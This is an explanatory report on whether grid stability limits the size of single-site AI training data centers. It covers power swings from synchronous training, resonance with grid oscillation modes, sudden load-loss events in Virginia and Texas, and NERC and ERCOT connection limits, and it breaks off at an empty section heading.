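# Grid stability and the choice between single-site and multi-site AI training

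## Why large training runs trouble the grid, and what would count as a limit

AI developers train their largest models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working on one job. The chips compute and pause in sync, so a data center's power draw can rise and fall steeply within a second. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), the data center industry first noticed these swings in 2023, when the first very large training clusters came online. Since then, the clusters have grown to draw as much power as a city. Their swings now affect the power plants and transmission lines around them, and when such a site disconnects without warning, the regional grid has to absorb the sudden drop in demand.

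A developer can address grid stability problems by steadying the load at one site, or by multi-site training, which spreads one run across data centers with separate grid connections. The question is whether grid stability will limit the size of a single training site or push developers to split their runs.

The largest sites have just reached a gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power (the capacity for computing hardware alone), ahead of Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW. These are estimates, and each could be off by a factor of about 1.4. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

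### One step of training

A model learns in steps. At each step, every chip takes its own slice of a batch of training data, runs the model forward to get predictions, then works backward to compute a gradient, which is a list of small changes to the model's weights that would reduce its errors on that slice. Because the gradients differ from slice to slice, the chips combine them in an all-reduce, an exchange that sums or averages the gradients and leaves every chip with the same result. Each chip then applies the same update, and the next step begins. In this method, called synchronous training, no chip can continue until all of them have finished the exchange.

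A chip draws close to its maximum rated power while it computes. Its draw can fall close to idle while it exchanges data with other chips, because its arithmetic circuits then have little to do. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) shows this pattern in data from production clusters at Microsoft. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the drop at about 80% for NVIDIA's H100 chip and estimates that a job on 50,000 chips might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

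Engineers can shorten the wait for the exchange by letting chips send some results while they still compute others. Most jobs still have a significant wait at the end of each step, according to Choukse and colleagues. The wait may recur every second or less, or only every few tens of seconds, depending on the scale of the job. The job also pauses at checkpoints to save its state to storage, so that a hardware failure does not wipe out its progress.

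*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes several patterns in the power a data center draws during training: brief dips while the chips synchronize, bursts of high power with short idle gaps between them, and a sustained square wave. Utilities have seen such patterns in practice. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a swing on the grid of the utility Dominion, repeating about every two and a half seconds, that was at first mistaken for a stability problem in the grid itself. According to the Uptime Institute, inference, the running of a finished model for its users, does not create similar patterns.

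### How a grid keeps its balance

Power plants have to produce what customers use from moment to moment. For a century this has been manageable partly because there are many customers and their demand rises and falls out of step, which *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood et al., 2026) calls load diversity. In a heatwave, millions of air conditioners run, but their compressors switch on and off at different times, so total demand stays smooth. On residential lines, the actual peak is 30–70% below the sum of the customers' individual peaks. A synchronous training job removes this averaging because its processors raise and lower their power use together.

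A grid's frequency shows whether supply and demand match. In the United States the current alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz, or Hz), and all the conventional generators on a synchronous grid, such as the Eastern, Western or Texas grid, turn in lockstep with it. If demand exceeds supply, the generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation and slow down, and if supply exceeds demand, they speed up. Engineers call this rotational energy the grid's inertia, and it gives the grid a few seconds to correct an imbalance.

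Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, work through a small example: a grid with 30,000 MW of demand and thirty generators of 1,000 MW each. One generator fails. The other 29 hold about 4 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy apiece, roughly 116 in total, and customers now take an extra gigawatt-second out of that store every second. Rotational energy grows with the square of speed, so a small percentage loss of energy costs half that percentage in speed:

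rate of frequency change ≈ 60 Hz × 1 GW ÷ (2 × 116 GW·s) ≈ 0.26 Hz per second

In most of the United States, automatic switches start cutting off customers at 59.5 Hz. The example grid would reach that frequency in about two seconds if nothing else happened. The same arithmetic applies when the grid suddenly loses demand instead of supply, except that frequency rises.

Generators sense the change in frequency and open or close the valves that feed their turbines. Their output typically changes by 0.3% to 2% of capacity per second, which is 3 to 20 MW per second for a 1,000 MW plant. In the example, output begins to rise after a little over half a second, and frequency stops falling after about three seconds, just above 59.6 Hz.

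That first response is brief, and it can increase supply only if plants are running below full output. Over longer periods, the limit is a plant's ramp rate, which is how fast it can change its output. Jensen and colleagues give 10 to 20 MW per minute for fast gas turbines, while the chips change their draw in milliseconds.

### A 1 GW example site

The example used here is a site with 1 GW of IT power that connects at one point to one synchronous grid and runs a single synchronous job on all its chips. This is about the size of today's largest sites, and results for 1 GW are easy to rescale. Assuming a single job is pessimistic, because a data center can run many workloads in parallel, as Epoch AI points out. The 1 GW excludes cooling and other overhead, which would bring the whole facility's peak to 1.2 to 1.4 GW under Epoch AI's default multipliers.

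This site's relative size depends on the grid that supplies it. The demand and supply-loss figures below come from Denholm and colleagues, and the last column divides 1 GW by average demand.

| Grid | Average demand, 2018 | Largest sudden loss of supply in planning studies | 1 GW as a share of average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 354 GW | 4,500 MW | 0.3% |
| Western | 100 GW | 2,626 MW | 1.0% |
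| Texas | 43 GW | 2,750 MW | 2.3% |

Texas has grown since. With the average of about 54 GW that Bashir and colleagues report, the share there falls to 1.8%.

The example site draws fewer megawatts than the sudden loss of supply that each of the three grids already plans to survive. This is only mildly reassuring, because planners expect a large power plant to fail now and then, not to fail and come back every few seconds for weeks. A loss of demand also pushes frequency upward, where different limits apply, and these totals don't measure the effect on voltage in the lines near the site.

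### Three stability problems

Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, a notice from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, lists rapid load change, sudden load drops and oscillations as risks. NVIDIA, a chip maker, gives much the same list. People often call all of these "volatility", which is unhelpful because they have different causes and a fix for one may not fix another.

A repeated power swing can do harm even when average demand matches the forecast perfectly, because the danger comes from its timing. Groups of generators in different parts of a grid have natural frequencies at which they swing against each other, and so do the sections of a single turbine shaft. Engineers call these oscillation modes. If the rhythm of a load comes close to one of these frequencies, each cycle reinforces the movement, and a fairly small load can sustain a large forced oscillation.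 Choukse and colleagues warn that prolonged resonance in a turbine shaft risks metal fatigue or outright failure.

The risk of widespread oscillation is greatest for cycles between 0.1 and 2 Hz, according to *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026), a voluntary guideline from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Cycles in that range last from half a second to ten seconds, about as long as a step in many training jobs. A site's size alone is therefore a poor guide to this risk. A software change that alters the step length could make a harmless 1 GW site troublesome.

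Fast ramps are one-off or irregular changes in power. When a job starts, all the chips go from idle to full power, and when it ends or crashes, they drop back. Jensen and colleagues measured a job on H100 chips and scaled the results up to a 40 MW cluster. During a computation fault, power fell at a rate of 193.7 MW per second, so the cluster shed most of its load in about a fifth of a second. Planned starts and stops are easier to handle than faults, which happen without warning, because the operator can alert the grid and bring chips up in groups. According to NVIDIA, generation can take anywhere from one minute to 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. NERC notes that most current balancing metrics cover intervals of 30 minutes or more and could miss large deviations within a minute.

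Data centers can cause a sudden loss of load even when they aren't running a training job. When a short circuit on a transmission line makes the voltage dip, protective equipment in each affected data center switches it to batteries and backup generators. The grid loses all of their load at once, as it did in Northern Virginia in July 2024, when about 1,500 MW disappeared within seconds. The remedy is ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a short disturbance. ESIG (2026), an association of grid engineers, lists ride-through separately from ramp rates, variability and cycling.

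How much load drops out depends on where the fault occurs and how much voltage-sensitive equipment is nearby, so several medium-sized data centers on the same lines can be worse than one very large campus elsewhere. The return of all that demand is also a problem, because sites may stay off for minutes or hours, and the grid operator may have to shut down power plants in the meantime to restore the balance.

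### Shortage is a separate problem

Apart from the problem of swings, a grid can lack the power plants or transmission lines to serve a new site. This more familiar obstacle also affects the choice between one site and several. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, available power determines where gigawatt-scale sites go, which is why so many are heading for the American South and Midwest. Epoch AI also gives shortage as a reason to split a run, because a developer with several locations can use spare capacity wherever it exists.

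One way to tell a capacity problem from a stability problem is to imagine replacing the site with a perfectly steady load of the same size that never disconnects unexpectedly. If that load still couldn't connect to the grid, the problem is capacity. If it could connect but the real site couldn't, the problem is stability. The 10 GW campus that Bashir and colleagues consider would draw the equivalent of 11.7% of peak demand in Texas and 38.6% in New England. It would need new power plants and lines even if its demand never varied.

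The categories overlap only in reserve generation. Operators have to keep extra generation in reserve to follow a fluctuating site, and that generation cannot also serve other customers. A steady load would not need this reserve, so it counts as a stability problem. Otherwise the two categories are separable, and NERC covers resource adequacy, its term for having enough generation, in a separate chapter from stability. NERC has also stressed that peak demand is only one of several ways large loads affect reliability.

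It follows that a developer who trains across two states has not thereby shown that stability limits anything.

### What would count as a limit

A requirement is a binding constraint if removing it would change the size, location or date of the site that a developer builds. Many real requirements are not binding in this sense. There are roughly four possible outcomes.

The first is no effect, because the equipment that developers would buy anyway keeps the load within bounds. We would then expect ever larger sites to connect without special conditions on how their demand varies, and later monitoring to show no trouble. A lack of reported incidents would be weaker evidence, especially where nobody has installed instruments fast enough to record the swings.

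The second is added cost. Grid operators limit swings or ramps in power draw, developers pay for batteries or accept some wasted energy, and the site goes ahead at the same size and on the same date. Evidence would be connection agreements that include such limits, followed by purchases of equipment to meet them. The cost matters relative to everything else at the site. Epoch AI puts construction and IT equipment for Stargate Abilene at $32 billion, so even $320 million of smoothing equipment (anything that makes the site's draw from the grid steadier than the chips' draw) would add only 1%. A cost becomes binding when it leads the developer to choose a smaller site or a different one.

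The third is delay. In its guideline, NERC asks for verified computer models of a site before it first draws power, and for some tests to be repeated as the site grows, all of which takes time. NERC also argues that sites designed for reliability from the outset can connect faster, so stricter requirements might save time overall. Evidence of this limit would be a dated record of a site that had its chips installed and enough power available but was held up by a stability study or a failed test. The single-site record is doubling every ten months, so a site that opens ten months late faces a record twice as high as it would have on its planned opening date.

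The fourth is a hard cap on size. NERC says that where an uncontrolled disconnection would endanger the system, the responses could include "imposing demand limits on large loads". A written limit in megawatts would be strong evidence if it were based on a stability study and remained in force after the developer had offered every practical remedy. A limit on swings in demand is much weaker evidence, because a site that smooths its load can keep growing without exceeding it.

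Claims that projects were refused should be checked against the same standard. Jensen and colleagues write that some recent projects "have been denied because of the instability" that training can cause, but they cite only one news story, about a rejected 100 MW gas-powered campus in North Carolina. That campus is a tenth the size of the example site and far smaller than sites that already operate, so its rejection is poor evidence for a general ceiling. Even a real cap would apply only to a particular connection point. A developer who could find a stronger one elsewhere could build a site of the same size there, though perhaps on a different date.

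## Estimating the power swing and comparing it with what a grid tolerates

Because of resonance, an engineer assessing a site needs to know the frequency of its power swing as well as the swing's size in megawatts. Both depend on how far the training job's power draw falls at each pause, how long the pause lasts, and how often pauses occur.

### The frequencies in a real training job

In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA published power readings from a large training job on racks of H100 chips and broke them down by frequency. This is possible because any repeating pattern is a sum of sine waves. The slowest wave repeats once per cycle of the pattern, and the others run at whole-number multiples of that rate. In this job, most of the energy lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of five seconds down to a third of a second.

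Many of a grid's oscillation modes fall in the same frequency range. Whole regions joined by long transmission lines oscillate against each other below 1 Hz, and generators in the same plant or neighboring plants do so at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. Turbine shafts oscillate at 7 Hz and above. Choukse and colleagues describe their trace as close to the modes of both shafts and long lines, but the shaft modes they list start at more than twice the top of the trace's main range, so only the weaker, faster components of the swing reach them.

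NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) gives narrower bands for the dominant modes of the three main American grids. The last column below converts them into step lengths.

| Grid | Dominant modes | Matching step length |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.16–0.33 Hz | 3.0–6.3 seconds |
| Western | 0.24–0.42 Hz | 2.4–4.2 seconds |
| Texas | 0.60–0.75 Hz | 1.3–1.7 seconds |

NERC advised designers of turbine controls to avoid timers that repeat at these intervals. Training engineers could follow the same advice, since the length of a training step depends partly on choices such as batch size, but they would have to check the step length again whenever the job changed.

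### The swing at the 1 GW site

Choukse and colleagues report that chips use more than half of a server's power. Suppose the chips use exactly half of the example site's 1 GW, their draw falls by 60% at each pause, and everything else stays steady. The site's draw then falls by 30%, a swing of 300 MW from peak to trough. The 80% drop that Jensen and colleagues give for the H100 would make the swing 400 MW. A job that overlaps most of its communication with computation would cause a smaller swing. So 300 MW is a middle-of-the-range assumption, and a developer with real measurements should use those instead.

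The simplest pattern to work with is a square wave. The site draws 1,000 MW for 70% of each step and 700 MW for the other 30%. Its average draw is 910 MW, and a meter that averages over a minute would show a flat line. The main component of the swing is the sine wave that repeats once per step. Its amplitude, which engineers measure from the middle of the wave to its top, is:

amplitude = (2 × swing ÷ π) × sin(π × share of the step at full power)

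= (2 × 300 MW ÷ π) × sin(0.7π) ≈ 155 MW

This component swings by about 310 MW from peak to trough, slightly more than the square wave itself, and the faster components cancel the excess. The formula doesn't include the length of the step, which sets the frequency of the swing but not its size.

The answer is sensitive to both assumptions. The table gives the amplitude of the main component, in megawatts, for the same 1 GW site.

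| Dip in the site's draw | Full power for 50% of the step | Full power for 70% | Full power for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64 | 52 | 20 |
| 30% | 191 | 155 | 59 |
| 80% | 509 | 412 | 157 |

Shortening the pause from 30% to 10% of the step cuts the main frequency component of the power swing by more than 60%, but the draw still falls by 300 MW during each pause. Engineers who overlap communication with computation could therefore greatly reduce the risk of resonance and still exceed a limit on the peak-to-trough swing.

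The faster components also matter. In the base case, the component at twice the step rate has an amplitude of 91 MW. A three-second step has its main component at 0.33 Hz, well away from the Texas modes, but its second component is at 0.67 Hz, in the middle of them. With a one-second step, the eighth component is at 8 Hz, where shafts can resonate, and still has an amplitude of about 23 MW. The 23 MW figure assumes all the chips pause at the same instant, and small differences in timing between racks would lower it.

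### One large job or many small ones

In a synchronous job, the power swings of all the chips add up in full, so doubling the number of chips doubles the swing. The swings of unrelated jobs partly cancel. If N equal jobs each have a swing of amplitude A and their timing is random, the squares of the amplitudes add, so the typical total is A × √N. A single synchronous job of the same combined size would have a swing of A × N.

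At the example site, a single job produces a swing of 155 MW. Ten unrelated jobs of 100 MW each would produce a swing of about 49 MW (15.5 MW × √10), and a hundred jobs of 10 MW each about 15.5 MW. Bashir and colleagues argue that much of this load diversity would return if developers spread the same chips over hundreds of sites with independent workloads. Sites working in lockstep on one synchronous run would not provide this diversity, because they are still parts of one job.

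The square-root rule also describes typical conditions, but a grid operator has to plan for the worst ones. Two jobs with steps of 2.00 and 2.02 seconds drift out of step and line up again about every three and a half minutes. Their swings add almost in full for a while around each alignment, and a limit that applies at all times has to allow for that.

### How resonance multiplies a swing

A mode behaves roughly like a weight on a spring. Left alone after one push, it swings back and forth while friction and other losses drain its energy, and the damping ratio expresses how quickly that happens. Under a push at the mode's own frequency, the swing grows until the losses in each cycle equal the energy that the push adds. At that point:

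amplification = 1 ÷ (2 × damping ratio)

The amplification is 10 at a damping ratio of 5% and 50 at 1%. It is relative to the movement that a very slow push of the same strength would cause. With an amplification of 10, a 155 MW swing in load does not become a 1,550 MW swing on the lines, because the effect also depends on how strongly the site's location is coupled to the mode.

For a mode at 0.25 Hz with 5% damping, the swing reaches about two thirds of its final size in 13 seconds, or roughly three cycles, so a training job that runs for weeks would reach the full effect almost at once. Stopping the job for a few seconds now and then would not help much, but changing the frequency at which its power draw varies would. If that frequency is 20% below the mode's, the amplification at 5% damping falls from 10 to about 2.7.

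Choukse and colleagues write that damping ratios "much greater than 1 are desirable" and warn that periodic loads can be dangerous even when the ratios exceed one. This is confusing because, under the usual definition, a system with a ratio above one returns to rest without oscillating. They are almost certainly giving percentages, as NERC does in the reports they draw on. A mode with a damping ratio slightly above 1% would amplify a periodic push at its own frequency nearly fifty times, which would explain the warning.

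### The Florida oscillation of January 2019

The best-documented test of these ideas occurred at a gas plant in Florida on January 11, 2019. A voltage sensor connection failed, and the steam turbine's controls wrongly indicated that the turbine was producing more power than the generator was delivering. The controls closed the steam valves to protect the turbine, reopened them, and registered the same false imbalance. This cycle repeated about every four seconds for 18 minutes, until the plant's staff shut the turbine down.

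A four-second cycle has a frequency of 0.25 Hz, very close to a natural mode of the Eastern grid. The whole grid began to oscillate, and power flows swung by about 50 MW as far away as New England. Grid operators noticed quickly but could not find the source. Their shared hotline was out of order, so they had to phone one another individually. They confirmed the cause only several hours after the oscillation stopped.

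Choukse and colleagues give a figure of about 200 MW for the Florida turbine that drove the oscillation, and point out that a large training job could exceed it. NERC reports this figure as the turbine's peak-to-peak swing, so its amplitude was about 100 MW. The 1 GW site's 300 MW swing should therefore be compared with 200 MW, or its 155 MW main component with about 100 MW. By either measure, the site's swing is about one and a half times as large as the turbine's. A site of about 670 MW with the same 30% dip would match the turbine.

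NERC sets out three conditions for strong resonance: the disturbance must be close to the mode's frequency, it must come from a place where the mode is sensitive, and the mode must be weakly damped. The Florida turbine met the first two, but the mode's damping ratio was 12.9%, so the formula gives an amplification of only 3.9. At a damping ratio of 5%, the effect would have been about two and a half times as large with the same turbine and nearly four times as large with the example site.

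By the simple formula, an oscillation with 12.9% damping should have leveled off in well under a minute, but this one kept growing. On one 230-kilovolt line, the voltage swing went from about 4 to about 8 kilovolts, although the turbine's own swing stayed constant. NERC could not explain the growth. An engineer who relies on the formula should leave a margin for swings larger than it predicts.

One faulty connection at one plant made the grid oscillate across half a continent, but the event did no serious harm, and NERC did not class it as a reportable disturbance. A training site could repeat it only with a suitable step length, a sensitive location and an operator who let it continue. Staff will shut down a turbine that oscillates like this because it is broken, but a training job that pauses every four seconds is working as intended, so its operator may see no reason to stop it.

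### What a utility can specify

Choukse and colleagues sort the limits utilities can set on power swings into limits on how power changes over time and limits on the frequencies at which it varies.

The first group includes a maximum ramp rate, up and down, in megawatts per second. If the example site's draw falls by 300 MW in a tenth of a second, it is ramping at 3,000 MW per second. Utilities can also set a dynamic range, which is how much the draw may vary, at any speed, before the ramp limits apply.

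In *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a non-binding alert sent to grid companies in May, NERC asks planners to collect each site's maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute. A rate averaged over a whole minute would miss the problem, because the example site's load could swing by 300 MW sixty times in that minute and finish where it started.

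A frequency limit targets resonance directly. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 20% cap on the share of the swing's energy between 0.1 and 20 Hz. The 1 GW site would fail, since its main component alone holds about 63% of the energy. A site with a 1 MW swing of the same shape would also fail, because the cap doesn't depend on the swing's size. A cap in megawatts within each band would be more useful, and NERC's guideline recommends that planners set limits on both amplitude and frequency. It also suggests that operators could ask sites to postpone oscillating work while a mode's damping is unusually low.

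Choukse and colleagues give one worked example in megawatts, in which a utility allows the power draw of a 100 MW job to vary within a range of 10 MW, or 10% of the load. NVIDIA's GB200 chip has a built-in power floor that keeps its draw from falling too far, but this would still leave a range of at least 20%, so it could not meet the limit alone. If a utility allowed the 1 GW site the same 10%, the range would be 100 MW and the site would have to remove two thirds of its swing.

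ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, proposed a much stricter rule in February 2026, with the same 10 MW limit on power variation for every large computing site. *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) gives the wording proposed in June, under which peak-to-peak variation at frequencies from 0.1 to 55 Hz may not exceed 10 MW in any rolling five seconds. Five seconds is half a cycle at 0.1 Hz, just long enough for the slowest oscillation in the range to go from trough to peak.

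The 1 GW site's swing is thirty times that limit, so the site would have to remove about 97% of the swing. With a 30% dip, the largest site that could comply without smoothing is 33 MW. As a percentage of site load, the allowed variation shrinks as sites grow, from 10% at 100 MW to 1% at 1 GW and 0.2% at 5 GW, the upper end that ESIG's *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025) gives for training loads taken together.

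Ten megawatts is a twentieth of the Florida swing, which the Eastern grid survived, but ERCOT is concerned about damage to the shafts of nearby generators. Unrestricted variation "could cause catastrophic generator damage", as Zhang and Rose (2026) warned in *Large Load Power Variation Requirement Consideration*. Shafts lose very little energy with each twist, so even small power swings at the wrong frequency can build up into large oscillations. The limit covers a wide range of frequencies because generator shafts resonate at different frequencies and a site's pattern of power use can change over time. A developer could fairly object that a site far from any vulnerable shaft shouldn't have to meet the same limit. ERCOT's answer is that a single limit makes connection faster because it avoids a special study for every combination of site and generator.

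A limit on each site also doesn't cap the combined swing of several sites. Ten 100 MW sites could each swing by 10 MW, and together by 100 MW if they moved in step. ERCOT's *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) notes that several sites may produce correlated swings and that a remedy would then have to be developed. Until one exists, the rule would give developers a reason to divide a run among smaller sites even where doing so didn't help the grid.

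*Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) lists grid companies outside Texas, in Alberta, Wisconsin and Long Island, that are also proposing limits, some of them on amplitude within particular frequency bands. In Ontario, IESO's *Technical Requirements for Large Computational Loads Connecting to the Ontario Power System* (2026) has separate clauses for damping, periodic oscillation, load fluctuation and ramping. None of these requirements explicitly limits a site's total size.

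Enforcing limits on power oscillations will take better instruments. Grid operators mostly watch for oscillations with phasor measurement units, sensors that report the voltage and current on a line 30 to 120 times a second. According to Chatterjee, the industry standard guarantees their accuracy only up to 2 or 5 Hz, depending on the class of sensor. Above that, the sensor's filtering can make an oscillation look smaller than it is, so a site might seem to comply when it doesn't. Recorders that capture the raw waveform thousands of times a second avoid this problem but produce far more data to transmit and store.

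### Oscillations traced to data centers

Operators have linked several oscillations to large computing loads. Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, describes two in Texas. In July 2024, ERCOT saw swings of about 40 MW in the data from a large load. In October it recorded an oscillation at about 23 Hz of about 50 MW from peak to peak, five times the limit it later proposed. A sensor that reports 30 times a second can't represent a 23 Hz oscillation, and at best would show a false one at 7 Hz.

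Electranix (2025), an engineering firm that ERCOT hired to study the danger to generators, cites the 23 Hz event as evidence that such oscillations occur in practice. The event is weak evidence about AI training, however, because NERC attributes an oscillation in Texas, apparently the same one, to interactions between control systems at a cryptocurrency mine. NERC's guideline attributes an oscillation at a data center in Dominion's territory to the same cause. *Understanding the Inception of 14.7 Hz Oscillations Emerging from a Data Center* (Mishra, 2025) reports that this oscillation lasted two hours and then died away by itself. In both cases, power electronics were interacting badly with the grid or with each other. That could happen at a site running any kind of workload, and steadier training would not necessarily prevent it.

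The Dominion swing that repeated every two and a half seconds fits a training job much better. At 0.4 Hz, it is within the main frequency range of the production trace and slightly above the dominant modes of the Eastern grid. In July 2025, power on a 230-kilovolt line in a part of Dominion's territory full of data centers appeared to swing by 10 to 15 MW after a nearby line went out of service, which set off loading alarms.

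NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" among the reasons for its May alert. NERC doesn't give their sizes or locations, so they are hard to assess. Oscillations with published sizes range from about 10 to 50 MW, well below the Florida turbine's 200 MW and the example site's 300 MW, though the largest sites are now big enough to exceed both.

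That gap may exist because developers already smooth their largest jobs, split each site among several jobs, or run at step lengths that happen to miss the local modes. Some swings may also go unrecorded for lack of fast instruments, but this is a poor explanation for the slow ones. Ordinary sensors handle oscillations below 2 Hz well, and operators across the Eastern grid saw one within minutes in 2019, so a 300 MW swing at 0.25 Hz would be hard to miss today.

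### What simulations can add

Researchers use simulated grids to avoid damaging real ones. Kwon, Mukherjee and Adetola (2025), in *Operational Risks in Grid Integration of Large Data Center Loads*, placed a cluster of three data centers on a standard test grid with 68 connection points, 16 generators and 35 loads. They took power patterns from a computing cluster at MIT and added artificial ones for inference. The patterns included sudden spikes, a jump to a sustained high level, like the start of a training job, and a persistent oscillation of nearly 20% from peak to peak. They tracked how much stress each change put on neighboring parts of the grid.

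Such a model is useful for showing which modes a load excites, whether a steep ramp weakens the damping of a mode, and which of two locations is worse. In related work on the same test grid, sharp bursts of demand reduced the damping of modes between 0.4 and 0.7 Hz until the grid became unstable. This danger differs from resonance because the load reduces the grid's own ability to damp oscillations, an effect the amplification formula leaves out.

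The model can't show how many megawatts a real grid will tolerate, because amplification is very sensitive to damping, which depends on the generators and control settings that the researchers choose. Kwon and colleagues also connect their data centers through a type of inverter that helps support the grid's frequency, with storage or local generation behind it. Many real sites lack this equipment. The scaled-up power pattern of a shared university cluster may also differ greatly from that of a hundred thousand chips running one job.

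Fast oscillations need a different kind of simulation. Standard planning models represent voltages and currents as smooth 60 Hz waves and leave out the fastest control systems, so, as Yazdanpanah points out, they cannot reproduce oscillations like the 23 Hz one in Texas. A model that follows the waveform moment by moment can reproduce them, but it needs details of the equipment inside the data center. When ERCOT simulated the October 2024 event this way, it had to assume typical values for transformers and other missing data, and it left out the facility's protection settings and network layout.

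To set a defensible limit for a particular connection point, planners would need a detailed model of the surrounding grid and high-speed recordings of the actual training job's power draw. NERC recommends that they gather data on the amplitude and frequencies of a site's load. Developers already have most of this data because they can measure their own chips' power use long before a new site opens.

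## Reading the limits on sudden disconnection and the rules for connecting

Unlike power swings, sudden disconnections usually begin outside the site, and their size depends on how data centers protect their equipment. Real disconnections are also much better documented than real swings.

### How a line fault becomes load loss

When a conductor breaks or lightning damages a transmission line, current rushes toward the short circuit and voltage drops across the surrounding area. Relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers to isolate the line, typically in less than a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. Many faults are temporary, so the breakers close again automatically to test the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen.

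Servers tolerate only very short voltage dips, so data centers have uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) that take over when grid voltage falls. NERC's *Incident Review* describes how the main types behave. A battery UPS takes the load immediately and returns it to the grid when the voltage is back to normal, so the grid loses the load only briefly. A rotary UPS draws on a spinning flywheel while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to reconnect the load to the grid by hand. Some data centers also have controls that count voltage dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, move the load to backup power until staff switch it back.

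The servers keep running, but the sudden loss of demand pushes up the grid's frequency. Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines, and the higher voltage can make other data centers disconnect.

### Virginia in 2024 and 2026

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The breakers at each end tried three times to restore the line, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. With each fault, voltage in the area dipped to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds. About 1,260 of the 1,500 MW disconnected at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. NERC talked to the data centers' owners and concluded that dip counters had caused most of the loss.

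Frequency on the Eastern grid rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, although operators had to switch off equipment that supports voltage. The 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes a much larger event two years later. A conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. Relays cleared the fault within two or three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), and did so again after each failed attempt to restore the line. Dominion recorded a loss of 2,970 MW about 24 seconds after the line first opened, and another 1,099 MW about a minute later. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the surrounding region, high voltage caused by the first loss triggered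 the second.

PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss it has experienced. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) gives roughly 3,000 MW, which matches the first wave alone. The load came from two separate clusters of data centers, in Loudoun and Prince William counties. Dominion's timeline shows four faults on the line before the first wave. That would again fit disconnection by dip counters, but the findings were still preliminary in August.

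Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. Operators rebalanced generation within nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows, and the data centers returned within half an hour. This was a fairly mild outcome for the loss of 3,800 MW of demand, partly because the Eastern grid is so large. The loss was about 1.1% of that grid's average demand, whereas in Texas it would be about 7%.

### What ERCOT's thresholds measure

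ERCOT has published several limits in megawatts that are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it measures | How ERCOT uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 MW | Sudden load loss across the whole Texas grid | Study result from 2025, for certain operating conditions |
| 3,200 MW | Computational load in one area that a single fault could trip | Current threshold for restricting groups of sites |
| 1,000 MW | Load cut off because the equipment that supplies it has failed | Design rule for new connections |

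ERCOT's *Large Load Survey and Request for Information of Voltage Ride-Through Capabilities* (2025), a notice to companies in the Texas market, explains the 2,600 MW figure. If more load than that disconnects suddenly, grid frequency could exceed the limit that ERCOT uses in its studies. Generators and other loads might then disconnect too, and outages could cascade across the state.

This figure depends on assumptions about the grid and the data centers. According to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025), the study assumed that disconnected load stayed off, although some UPS systems reconnect it within seconds. Grid batteries supplied 582 MW of the capacity available to push frequency back down. More batteries with spare capacity to respond, or data centers that reconnected quickly, would let the grid survive a larger initial loss.

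By December 2025 ERCOT was using a limit of 3,200 MW. ERCOT's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) state that cascading outages become a risk when one area has this much computational load prone to tripping at low voltage. The limit therefore applies to the combined load of all the vulnerable sites that one fault could affect.

*Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) shows how ERCOT applies the limit on sudden disconnection. The study modeled about 20 GW of large loads at their full approved capacity and simulated faults at 147 points on the grid. It found four groups of sites, two in West Texas and two in the north, that could each lose between 5,438 and 5,957 MW of load from a single fault. Each group now draws less than 3,200 MW, so losses that large could happen only if the groups' demand grows.

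A 300 MW site that can't ride through a dip adds 300 MW to its group's vulnerable load, while a 5 GW site that can ride through adds nothing unless the fault cuts off its own supply. Ten vulnerable 400 MW sites on neighboring lines add as much as one vulnerable 4 GW campus. The threshold would limit a single site only if more than 3,200 MW of its load could not stay connected.

Cheng also gives a preliminary method for cases in which a fault cuts off a site that could otherwise have stayed connected. If that site draws less than 1,000 MW, ERCOT would subtract its load from the 3,200 MW. A 900 MW site would therefore leave 2,300 MW for the vulnerable sites nearby, even if its own equipment is excellent.

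### Why stronger transmission is not enough

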